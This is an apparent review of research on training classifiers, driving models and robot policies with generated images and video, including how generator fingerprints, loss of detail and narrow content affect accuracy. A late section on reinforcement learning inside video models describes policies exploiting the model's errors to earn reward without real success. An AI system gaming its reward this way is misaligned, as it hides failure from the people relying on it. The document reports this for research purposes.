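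The fingerprint in these images was apparently faint. A forensic classifier identified EDM's images with only 56% accuracy from pixels and 59% from frequencies, compared with 90% from pixels for StyleGAN3's images. A better classifier might have been more accurate, but this is fairly good evidence that a denoiser can make training data worse without leaving an obvious trace.

The team's explanation is that denoising pulls each picture towards a typical member of its class. As the number of denoising steps increased, a classifier trained on photographs became more confident about the pictures, and the pictures' features gathered near the centre of their class. Unusual examples, such as trucks seen from odd angles, would then become scarcer, and a network needs them to learn where one class ends and another begins.

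### Thirteen generators on the same test

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compare the widest range of generators. Each ResNet-50 in the table was trained on 100,000 images from one generator, which was prompted with only the class name. The last column gives the model's accuracy on new images from that generator. With 200 classes, guessing would score 0.5%.

| Training images | Year given in the paper | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on its own generator's images |
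|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
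| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator produced the best training data, and one of the two newest produced the worst. Stable Diffusion 3.0 produced better training data than every model from 2023, so the decline across newer models was not consistent, as the paper claims it was. Turbo models and Flux-schnell, which generate a picture in four steps, did worse than their slower counterparts.

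The last column rules out poor training as the explanation. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures had learned its task almost perfectly, but only for pictures from that generator. It might have relied on errors that Qwen-Image makes when drawing particular classes. Or the pictures Qwen-Image generates for any one class name might be so alike that the class is easy to recognise.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. The team represented each image by its CLIP features and measured two properties of every generated set. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Suppose photographs of a class fall into ten equally large groups, such as close-ups and night scenes, and a generator draws only one of them. Its density may be high, since every picture lands among real photographs,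 but its coverage is only about 10%. Accuracy on photographs was higher for generators with greater coverage and lower density. Sample pictures from the newer generators tended to have one sharp object in the centre and a plain or blurred background.

Detailed captions also increased coverage and accuracy on photographs, especially for the generators that did worst with class names alone. The same decoder produces the image whatever the prompt, so this improvement must have come mainly from better content. Much of the newest generators' failure with short prompts is therefore due to a lack of variety. Following a short prompt faithfully may even reduce variety further, as generators with higher prompt-following scores produced worse training data from class names. However, the captions came from the real training photographs, so they gave the generators information about real scenes that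 someone without photographs wouldn't have.

A classifier trained on photographs did comparatively well on the generated images, so those images evidently contain many of the cues that identify objects in photographs. But a network trained on an easy, narrow set of images may need only a few of those cues, and the ones it learns may not be enough to classify photographs.

### Texture, shape and fine detail

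Captions helped much less with fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one kind of classifier on depth maps, which record how far away each surface is and contain no colour or texture. Another kind, BagNet, processed only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it could not use overall shape. For each kind, they compared the accuracy of classifiers trained on generated images with that of classifiers trained on photographs. The gap was narrower for depth maps than for ordinary pictures, and wider for small patches. Captions clearly improved the depth classifiers but only slightly improved the patch classifiers.

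Filtering the images led to the same conclusion. Classifiers restricted to low frequencies behaved much like those trained on full images. The gap was wider for those restricted to high frequencies, and captions hardly reduced it.

Generated images therefore have a fault in their fine detail that richer prompts don't repair. The team argues that this fault matters partly because convolutional networks are biased toward texture. Later work disputes that bias, but the patch classifiers would reveal the fault either way because they can use only fine detail. These tests can't show whether the generators drew misleading detail or too little useful detail, since a patch classifier would fail on photographs in both cases.

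The images had also lost some of their original fingerprint because all were shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, most of them from 512. Halving an image's width and height turns a pattern that repeats every eight pixels into one that repeats every four, but a pattern that repeats every two pixels becomes too fine for the new grid. The classifiers therefore can't have depended much on the finest traces of upsampling.

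### Detecting and segmenting objects

The same decline appears when a model has to locate objects. The team trained Faster R-CNN to draw boxes around objects and DeepLabv3 to mark each class's pixels. SAM3 supplied the correct boxes and regions for both real and generated images. Average precision (AP) measures the accuracy of the boxes, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the accuracy of the marked regions. To compute mIoU, the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap is divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over classes.

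| Training images | AP on photographs | AP on own generator | mIoU on photographs | mIoU on own generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20.2 | | 75.2 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 49.3 | 71.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 11.0 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 81.9 |
| Flux-dev | 6.5 | 50.1 | 27.9 | 88.1 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 6.1 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 69.5 | 12.6 | 93.7 |

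(One summary table in the paper gives 47.6 as the mIoU for training on photographs. That number is really the AP when a box needs only 50% overlap to count as correct.)

Both models started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet photographs, but starting with features suited to photographs wasn't enough to protect them. The generated images came from class names alone, so most had a single large object in the middle, and training on them did little to teach a model to find small or partly hidden objects. Narrow content is therefore a likely cause here too, but the team didn't repeat the test with images generated from captions.

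### The autoencoder's share of the gap

The most direct test of the decoder's effect involves no image generation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed their ImageNet training photographs through three autoencoders, trained a ResNet-50 on each set of reconstructed images, and tested it on photographs that had not been through an autoencoder. They did this with unfiltered images and with filtered ones, applying the same filter in training and testing.

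| What the classifier saw | No autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Low frequencies only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| High frequencies only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

The restored photographs keep the real scenes and variety of ImageNet, so the losses come from the autoencoder. A classifier given only high frequencies lost about 14 percentage points. With the full image, it lost at most 3.3, probably because it could rely on coarser structure, which the round trip barely affected.

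These losses are small next to the whole gap between training on photographs and training on generated images:

| Generator | Whole gap | Loss from its autoencoder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.5 points | 2.5 points | 9% |
| SDXL | 42.5 points | 3.3 points | 8% |
| Flux-dev | 53.7 points | 2.4 points | 4% |

The autoencoder therefore can't be the main reason generated images make poor training data, at least for recognising objects in 200 varied classes. It could account for more of the problem in recognising aircraft, where small parts matter more.

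But the last column isn't an estimate of how much the fingerprint matters. In a round trip, the decoder receives codes computed from a photograph, whereas in generation it receives codes from the denoiser, which have errors of their own. Cozzolino and colleagues found such errors mainly at low and middle frequencies, where the autoencoder changes little. The round trip leaves out these errors, though they are part of a generated picture's fingerprint. The decoder might also behave differently on codes unlike those it was trained on. However, the 2.5 points include the effect of lost detail as well as of any added pattern, so even the autoencoder's own fingerprint may account for less than the table suggests.

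The Flux and Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoders scored within 0.1 points of each other on both full and high-pass images. This is puzzling because Flux's autoencoder stores four times as many numbers per position and alters photographs less, so one would expect a smaller loss whether the cause was missing detail or an added trace. The paper reports only one score for each combination, so variation between training runs could easily hide small differences between autoencoders.

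### A two-by-two test

Separating lost detail from reliance on the decoder's trace requires changing the test images as well as the training images. This gives four combinations, here labelled A to D:

| | Tested on original photographs | Tested on round-tripped photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original photographs | A | B |
| Trained on round-tripped photographs | C | D |

In D, the training and test images have gone through the same autoencoder. The model meets the detail it knows, so if D is lower than A, the likely reason is that the round trip destroyed useful information. In C, the trace is present in training and absent from the test. The total loss splits into two parts:

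A − C = (A − D) + (D − C)

where A − D reflects lost detail and D − C reflects the mismatch between training and test images.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured A and C but not D. For high frequencies and the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, A is 51.6% and C is 37.6%, a loss of 14 points. Without D, we can't tell how much of that loss comes from lost detail and how much from the mismatch. If D were 50%, lost detail would account for 1.6 points and the mismatch for 12.4. If D were 38%, lost detail would account for 13.6 points and the mismatch for 0.4.

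*Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) provides a medical example of B. It passed chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and gave them to an existing classifier, DenseNet-121, whose AUC for lung lesions fell from 0.766 to 0.728. In a second collection of X-rays, the classifier recognised most findings as well as before or slightly less well. Lung lesions can be small and faint, so the drop is consistent with a loss of fine detail. But an unfamiliar trace might also hurt a classifier trained on originals, and B can't be used to separate the two effects. The study used different images and a different network, so its results can't fill in the grid for ImageNet.

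Results for all four combinations exist for simpler kinds of damage. With Jo and Bengio's low-pass filter, the error rates are 5.2% for A, 23.4% for B, 6.4% for C and 7.1% for D. Lost detail therefore raised the network's error by 1.9 points, from A to D, and testing on originals reduced that increase by 0.7 points. Combination B would have badly overstated the harm of training on filtered pictures.

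Image compression is a closer parallel, since it also encodes and decodes a photograph. *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (Katakol, Elbarashy and colleagues, 2020) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, with images compressed either conventionally or by a method based on an autoencoder. Models trained on compressed images did better on originals than on compressed test images (in the terms above, C was higher than D). The benefit of the extra detail in the originals outweighed the harm from the mismatch between training and test images.

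D − C is the accuracy lost to the mismatch minus the accuracy gained from sharper test images, so the mismatch can reduce accuracy even when D − C is zero or negative. Katakol and colleagues showed this in their model by using a GAN to restore texture to the compressed training images while leaving the test images alone. Accuracy on original photographs improved. The GAN couldn't recover lost information such as the number on a licence plate, but it generated plausible leaves and road surfaces. This invented detail helped because its statistics were closer to those of the photographs that the model would be used on.

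*Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression* (2024), by contrast, found that models typically did best on images compressed as much as their training images, even when less compressed ones were available. It combined six levels of compression in training with the same six in testing, for classification, segmentation and detection. Both studies found a mismatch effect, but whether it outweighs the benefit of sharper test images seems to depend on the method and strength of compression, and possibly on the task. These results are therefore not a safe basis for guessing D for a generator's autoencoder.

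Measuring D would require only one more test of the networks that produced C, with no new training. A further test could use photographs passed through a second autoencoder that removes a similar amount of detail but leaves a different trace. A network that did well on its own autoencoder's pictures but badly on the second one's would depend on the particular trace, while a network that did well on both would have adapted only to smoother pictures.

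### Noise, blur and small attacks

Clean photographs are an easier test than the images cameras produce in use. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on generated images with models trained on photographs, testing both on images with ten kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression. It also tested them against an attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. The last two columns show the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

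| Model | Training images | Accuracy on clean photographs | Kept after damage | Kept after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 80.1% | 66% | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.9% | 34% | 5% |
| ViT-B | Photographs | 76.8% | 70% | 36% |
| ViT-B | Generated | 51.0% | 50% | 17% |
| CLIP | Photographs | 68.3% | 67% | 13% |
| CLIP | Generated | 55.1% | 43% | 4% |
| MoCo v3 | Photographs | 76.7% | 71% | 17% |
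| SynCLR | Generated | 80.5% | 62% | 9% |

MoCo v3 and SynCLR both learn features without labels, and a linear classifier was then fitted to each model's features using real ImageNet photographs. SynCLR trained on 600 million generated images and MoCo v3 on 1.2 million photographs, which explains how SynCLR could score higher on clean images. It lost that advantage when the images were corrupted. With shot noise, for example, SynCLR scored 43% and MoCo v3 scored 57%.

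The models probably handle noise poorly because real collections contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures and generated ones mostly don't, so the models never learned to tolerate such damage. The team gives the same explanation. Features tuned to unusually clean detail would have the same weakness. Loss of the generator's fingerprint can't explain the problem, because the test images are photographs, which don't carry that fingerprint even when clean.

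The wording of the prompts also affected accuracy and robustness. A ViT-B trained on 16 million images generated from class names alone kept 42% of its accuracy under common image corruptions. It kept 54% when the prompts used 80 templates, such as "high-quality photo of" followed by the class name. Captions raised clean accuracy more than the templates did, from 51% to 60%, but the share kept under corruption rose only to 44%. All three sets of images came from the same decoder, so its trace can't explain these differences.

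Training on generated images didn't make every weakness worse. When shape and texture conflicted, models trained on generated images tended to follow shape more often than models trained on photographs. The team suggests that the models learned to rely on shape because generated images vary a lot in shape but too little in texture, which would fit the patch classifiers' poor results. Results for backgrounds were mixed. When the background was replaced with one from another class rather than the same class, the ViT-B trained on generated images lost 5.4 points and the one trained on photographs lost 7.9. For ResNet-50, the losses were 8.5 and 5.7 points, respectively.

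### Where generated images help

Most of the poor scores so far come from models trained on generated images and tested directly on photographs. Such models do better when some real images are available to correct what they have learned. In the Aircraft experiment, Geng and colleagues needed 500,000 generated images to match the features that CLIP learned from 15,000 retrieved photographs. With a linear classifier fitted on real aircraft, both versions scored about 72%. Without that classifier, the version trained on photographs scored 39.5% and the one trained on generated images scored 28.9%. The model trained on generated images had learned useful features but used them poorly to classify aircraft.

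Training on a mixture of photographs and generated images can also work. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on 371 million images. Accuracy was 66% with photographs alone, 55% with generated images alone, and 66% with a mixture of the same total size. The model trained on the mixture also matched the one trained on photographs when test images had common kinds of damage, and its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. On Aircraft, however, adding generated images to all the retrieved photographs gave significantly worse results than using the photographs alone.

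More varied training images can help a lot, even without real labels. In the BigGAN experiment, Besnier and colleagues replaced half the training images with new ones after every pass. With this change, the correction from unlabelled photographs and ten times the usual training, the network reached 88.8% accuracy on real images, compared with 88.4% for a network trained on photographs. The longer training favours the generated images in this comparison, and telling apart ten distinct classes is an easy test. Still, the network reached this accuracy even though every generated image carried a fixed fingerprint.

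Kua and Song studied when adding generated images to real ones helps a classifier. They trained four kinds of generator on the same photographs as the classifier, so the generated images couldn't add information from other data, and used up to eight generated images for each real one. Across six datasets, the added images sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. They tended to help most when the team's classifiers could barely tell them from real ones and when a classifier trained on real images alone still had room to improve. On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were easier to tell from real ones tended to help less.

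This links forensic accuracy to usefulness more directly than most studies do, but it doesn't establish that the fingerprint caused the harm. The simplest generator, a variational autoencoder, also produced much blurrier images, with an FID of 113.9 on CIFAR-10 compared with at most 11.0 for the other three. The blur made its images both easier to identify and less detailed. Ordinary augmentation, which adds cropped, shifted or recoloured copies of the real photographs, also achieved most of the largest gains, with the same number of training steps and no generator.

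## Driving perception and robot policies trained on generated video

Developers of self-driving cars and robots have strong reasons to use generated video, because dangerous events are rare in recordings and costly to stage. Mistakes also matter more in driving and robotics than in sorting photographs. Most published studies test whether adding generated video raises a model's score on camera footage. The result depends on scene content, lost detail, label errors and training time as well as on the fingerprint. No published experiment appears to have changed only the fingerprint and measured the effect on a driving model or robot policy.

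### From maps and boxes to labelled video

A world foundation model is a large video generator, trained on general footage of the physical world, that engineers adapt to tasks such as driving. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that NVIDIA built on such a model. The system starts from a recorded drive annotated with a detailed map of lane lines, signs and crosswalks, and with a three-dimensional box around each road user. Software projects the map and boxes into the camera's view frame by frame, producing a moving line drawing of the drive.

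An added control network feeds this drawing into the video generator, which fills in the road, buildings and vehicles. A text prompt sets the weather and time of day, and a language model rewrites each drive's original description into seven versions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. A second generator can extend the front view to the car's other cameras. A vision-language model screens the clips for faults such as vanishing objects, and the team discarded about 3% of the clips.

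The boxes and lane lines that guided the generator also serve as labels for the new video, so one annotated drive becomes eight. These labels are accurate only if the generator followed the boxes and lines closely. A car drawn half a metre from its box is a labelling error, which would lower the same scores as a model's reliance on generator fingerprints.

Annotations can also come from a simulator, which lets engineers invent scenes. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SimWorld*, trained image generators on photographs of real surface mines, paired with object outlines and boxes. They then gave the generators outlines and boxes from a virtual mine. The smaller generator's images had an FID of 34.0 relative to real photographs, compared with 73.5 for the simulator's own images. NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a real-time version, in which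 an external simulator tracks the objects and the video model draws them. NVIDIA cautions that the suitability of such a simulator for training still requires independent validation.

Frames from these systems typically pass through a decoder, as in other latent generators. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the current version of its model family, uses the autoencoder of the video generator Wan 2.2, which encodes four frames as one step. Judging from this design, footage from Cosmos 3 may have a four-frame cycle like the one Wan 2.1 leaves.

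### What Cosmos-Drive-Dreams gained

Ren and colleagues first tested lane detection. They trained a model on 2,000 real clips, with or without added clips, and tested it on 2,800 other recordings. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false lanes. In the second row, the added clips were real clips altered with simple image filters imitating rain, fog and darkness.

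| Training data | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| With an equal number of filtered clips | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| With an equal number of generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

The comparison with real clips alone is probably unfair, because the model made 15 passes through its training data in every case, and adding an equal number of clips doubles the length of each pass. The filtered clips partly control for this. They account for 0.014 of the total gain of 0.034, which leaves 0.020 for what generated weather adds beyond simple filters.

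The gains shrank as real data increased. Adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised F1 in fog by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips but by only 2.4% with 20,000.

Adding generated clips to the training data raised average precision for vehicle detection from 0.299 to 0.337 with 2,000 real clips and from 0.459 to 0.489 with 20,000. On the public Waymo dataset, it rose from 0.625 to 0.634 with half as many generated clips as real ones, but only to 0.627 with an equal number. A test with six cameras showed a similar pattern. Reliance on a fingerprint could make extra generated footage less useful, but so could label errors or repeated road layouts.

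A model trained on 1,000 human-labelled clips plus generated ones matched a model trained on about 9,300 human-labelled clips. (The text gives 93,000, but the figure's caption and the size of the dataset show that this is an error.) The generated clips followed the annotations of up to 52,000 other drives, so the model also learned from many new road layouts, and the gain doesn't measure the value of the generator alone.

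The team also trained a driving policy, a network that predicts the car's path from nine past front-camera frames. They measured the average distance between the best predicted path and the car's actual path. With 30,000 real clips, adding three generated clips for each real one cut this error from 1.307 to 1.183. With 135,000 real clips, the error fell from 1.026 to 0.976. The team tested the policy on recordings, in which the car follows its original path whatever the policy predicts, so these results don't show how the policy would handle the consequences of its own mistakes.

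One of the policy experiments created the conditions for a source shortcut. The training data contained few sharp left turns and few scenes with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users, so the team generated about 3,000 extra clips of these situations. Because the generated clips all showed these situations, the generator's trace helped to predict what the car should do. On held-out camera recordings, the error fell from 0.774 to 0.692 for vulnerable road users and from 1.269 to 1.186 for left turns, while the general error hardly changed. A policy that had learned only the trace would not have improved on camera footage, so this one evidently learned something useful from the generated scenes, although it might also have used the trace when one was present.

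### Equal training time on nuScenes

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly unequal training time can distort comparisons between models trained with and without generated data. Earlier studies usually trained one model on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with a model trained only on real data, with half as many passes in total. Zeng and colleagues gave both models the same number of passes.

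The team used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 street scenes filmed with six cameras in and around cities, and trained on 28,130 real samples. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. Dream4Drive is the team's own generator, while Panacea and SubjectDrive are earlier ones.

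| Training data | Number of passes | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | Usual | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Real and 420 samples from Dream4Drive | Usual | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| Real only | Doubled | 38.4 | 50.4 |
| Real and Panacea | Doubled | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | Doubled | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Real and 420 samples from Dream4Drive | Doubled | 38.7 | 50.6 |

Panacea seems to add 2.6 points of mAP over the usual real-data training, but it scores 1.3 points lower than real-data training of the same length. Repeating the real data therefore helped slightly more than a phase of training on generated data. Dream4Drive's advantage with doubled training is only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance, since the team reports one score per set-up.

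Panacea's 1.3-point deficit may come from the perception model relying on Panacea's fingerprint, but smeared detail or objects drawn slightly outside their boxes could also cause it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weak results of earlier generators to content, because redrawing an existing street layout adds little that a model can learn.

Dream4Drive instead adds new objects to recorded scenes. It inserts a 3D model, such as a vehicle, and has a video generator redraw the scene around it. The team compared this with projecting the object directly onto the original frames, and ran both at a higher resolution. The table gives mAP.

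| Number of passes | Real only | Object pasted in | Scene redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Doubled | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Tripled | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Pasting leaves the background as the camera recorded it, while redrawing should spread the decoder's trace over the whole frame. The redrawn scenes still gave better results every time, so their realistic shadows and reflections must have outweighed any harm from the trace. But only about 1.5% of the training samples were edited, too few to show the effect of a large share. Every edited sample also contained an added object, so the model could have used the trace to detect the object, as with the inpainted objects discussed earlier.

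The choice of content affected the scores even when the generator stayed the same. Placing objects far from the car gave an mAP of 40.5, and placing them close gave 39.7, perhaps because close objects hide others. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates scenes that target the perception model's current weaknesses. On nuScenes, this gave an mAP 4.09 points higher than a baseline that replayed the existing dataset, with about half as many synthetic frames. If both methods used the same video model, the generator's fingerprint can't explain the difference.

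A generator can also narrow the gap between simulated and real video. *DriveCtrl* (2026) turns simulator input into realistic driving video. A segmentation model trained on this video did better on real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset than one trained on the simulator's own frames. The simulator's artificial look evidently hurt performance more here than any trace the generator added.

### Models that meet rendered streets

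More direct evidence on how driving models respond to unfamiliar image faults comes from a different technology, the neural radiance field (NeRF). A NeRF is a network fitted to recordings of one scene, which can then render that scene from new viewpoints. Engineers would like to test driving software in such scenes. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models trained on camera images respond to the renderings in the same way.

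They used nuScenes scenes recorded in daylight without heavy rain. They rendered views for which they also had the camera's image. Three of the models in the table detect objects, and MapTRv2 draws a map of lanes and road edges. The last two columns show mAP after they fine-tuned each model on data that included some rendered images.

| Model | Camera images | Rendered images | Rendered, after fine-tuning | Camera, after fine-tuning |
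|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 31.2 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 64.9 |

The team measured whether each model makes different mistakes on rendered and camera images, which low accuracy alone doesn't show. They scored the predictions on rendered images as if those on camera images were correct, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. Agreement was 46% for FCOS3D, 55% for PETR and 77% for BEVFormer, and it fell with distance from the car. Most of the disagreement came from missed or falsely detected objects. Size and orientation estimates for the objects the models did find suffered less.

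Fine-tuning also suggests how much of the gap came from lost detail. FCOS3D lost 18.7 points on rendered images and regained 10.0 after fine-tuning. The test images were the same, so missing detail can't have caused the errors that disappeared. More training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because fine-tuning with ordinary noise, blur and colour changes left FCOS3D at 13.5. About half the original gap therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with rendered images. For BEVFormer, the same calculation gives 2.6 of 9.3 points, so lost detail may matter more there, or fine-tuning may have been less effective.

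The team compared four measures of image quality with how closely BEVFormer's outputs agreed between real and rendered scenes. The measures were PSNR and SSIM, which compare pixel values and local structure; LPIPS, which compares a pretrained network's responses to both images; and FID. All four tracked agreement, LPIPS and FID most closely. A small error in pixel values therefore does not reliably mean that a perception model will treat a rendered image like a photograph.

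Fine-tuning on rendered images had little effect on performance with camera images, except for PETR, which lost 3.5 points. The rendered images may not have caused that drop, because PETR lost 4.6 points after fine-tuning with ordinary noise and blur. In another test, the team added rendered views with the car turned at various angles. MapTRv2's mAP on camera images from new locations rose from 26.6 to 27.5, so useful content in rendered images can outweigh their faults.

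These experiments don't measure reliance on a diffusion model's fingerprint, because a NeRF has its own typical faults. The renderer in this study, for example, treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians. The models had also learned from camera images before they were given rendered ones, which is the reverse of training on generated video and then driving on real roads.

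### What processing leaves of the trace

Perception models rarely receive frames exactly as the generator produced them. Ren and colleagues generated front-camera clips at 1280 by 704 pixels but trained mostly on 960 by 540 frames. At three quarters of the original width, an eight-pixel pattern repeats every six pixels, while a two-pixel pattern is too fine for the new pixel grid to represent. Unless proper filtering removes the two-pixel pattern before resizing, it turns into a false pattern that repeats every three pixels.

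The team also corrected the frames to match an ideal camera without lens distortion. If the correction stretches some parts of a generated frame more than others, it makes the spacing of a regular grid vary across the frame and blurs the grid's spectral peaks.

Processing also leaves regular patterns in camera footage. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the camera fills in the other two, and it usually reduces noise and sharpens edges as well. Many systems then compress the video. A generator may copy the resulting patterns from its training footage.

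Resizing and video compression remove most of the finest upsampling patterns, so a driving model is unlikely to rely on them. It could still recognise generated footage by cues that survive, such as a pattern the autoencoder repeats every few frames or low-frequency differences from real footage.

Processing can even make the source easier to recognise, for example when engineers mix uncompressed generated clips with compressed camera footage. Engineers could find out which traces remain by training a forensic classifier on exactly the frames the driving model receives. The two-by-two test, which includes camera footage passed through the generator's autoencoder, would then show whether the driving model's outputs depend on the autoencoder's trace.

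### Robots that learn from generated demonstrations

A robot policy turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. In imitation learning, it learns from demonstrations that pair each image with the action a skilled operator took. A video model can supply such pairs by predicting what the camera would see during a given sequence of actions, or by generating a video from which another network infers the actions. *DreamGen* (2025) takes the second approach. Other systems keep recorded demonstrations and change only the objects or background in the images.

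Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from real robots in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They trained a video model on recordings of a two-armed robot doing tasks such as grasping a mug, routing a rope and packing a box. A person could then record demonstrations by controlling the robot in the generated video instead of the physical robot. The team collected equal amounts of real and generated data from the same starting positions, and trained four kinds of policy on mixtures ranging from all real to all generated. They report that the policies performed comparably across the mixtures.

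With only generated data, every training frame after the first carried a trace of the video model's decoder, which the real robot's camera doesn't produce. A policy that depended heavily on this trace should have failed on the robot, so the trained policy's success is good evidence that generated video doesn't inevitably spoil a policy. But the result may not apply to other set-ups. The video model had learned from the same robot, so the generated scenes closely matched those in the test. The trace also carried little information about which action to take, because the generated demonstrations covered the same tasks and starting positions as the real ones. The result could be different if engineers used generated video only for recoveries from failed grasps, because the trace would then predict a particular kind of movement.

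*DexTouch-WM* (2026) comes closer to changing only the images. It compares policies trained on 200 real demonstrations with policies trained on the same set after 100 were replaced by generated versions. For each replacement, a video model kept the first image and the actions but generated new later images and touch signals. One policy, FTP-1, averaged 0.731 over four tasks on the physical robot when trained on real data alone and 0.694 when trained on the half-generated data. The effect depended on the policy and the task.

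The paired demonstrations still differ in more than fine texture. Given the same actions, the video model may show an object slipping when the real one stayed in the hand, and errors in the predicted touch signals could also harm the policy. Encoding and decoding the real images with the autoencoder would test the effect of the decoder alone, but no published robot study appears to have done this.

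*RoboScape* (2025) also reports that a policy trained only on generated data did nearly as well as one trained on real data. The task, lifting an object, comes from a standard set of robot benchmarks and apparently ran in a simulator.

A policy can also learn from generated video without receiving its pixels. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) reconstructs the movements of a humanoid robot and an object from generated clips, then trains a policy on these trajectories in a physics simulator. The decoder's texture can't become a visual shortcut for such a policy. Errors in the video's content still matter, because a hand that passes through a box produces a trajectory that is impossible in the simulator.

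### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed. Training in a video model is safer and cheaper than training on a robot, but the policy can exploit the model's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a small controller inside a learned model of a game. Such a controller can discover behaviour that works in the model but fails in the real game, usually by reaching situations where the model is wrong.

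Robot studies describe similar failures. *WoVR* (2026) describes a case where the video model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot fails. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes generated videos in which a distorted arm or vanishing gripper makes the task appear to progress. In another example, the video model shows a robot lifting a cup and emptying it, but the same actions fail to pick it up in a physics simulator. These are errors in the video's content, but a policy that relied on a generator's fingerprint could fail even if every predicted outcome were correct.

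The two problems could overlap. If certain movements make the generator produce faults that the reward system wrongly scores as success, training will favour those movements. The faults would then be a true shortcut, even if they looked like a slight change in texture. The published examples suggest this could happen but don't demonstrate it for low-level traces.

Despite these problems, training inside a video model can help on real robots. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports significant improvements on physical robots. Its video model predicts success or failure along with each frame, and the team repeatedly retrains it on attempts by the latest policy. *WoVR+* (2026), an extension of WoVR, also reports policy improvement and real-world results. Given these gains, the policies probably did not depend entirely on cues found only in generated frames, but a weaker dependence could still have limited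 how much they improved.

Policies can also behave differently in generated video. *Ctrl-World* (2025) ran the same policies from the same starting images on a real robot and in a video model. How well the policies followed instructions in the video model closely matched how well they did on the real robot, but details of movement differed. On the real robot, the policies tended to keep trying after a failed attempt, and the video model sometimes failed to reproduce this. The comparison can't show whether the look of the frames or wrong physics caused the differences.

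*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning without using decoded images. Its video model predicts latent codes for the next few seconds, and a reward model scores those codes directly for collisions, lane keeping and similar criteria. Traces that only the decoder adds therefore can't affect this training. The predicted codes still contain the denoiser's errors, which could mislead the reward model. The policy scored 87.7 on the NavSim v2 benchmark, which uses recorded scenes and simulated outcomes, so this isn't evidence from real roads either.

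### Could image decay act as a clock?

Long generated videos may contain another cue. A video model that works step by step uses its own frames as input for the next ones, so small errors can build up and degrade the image. A policy might learn to judge elapsed time from image quality. No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis.

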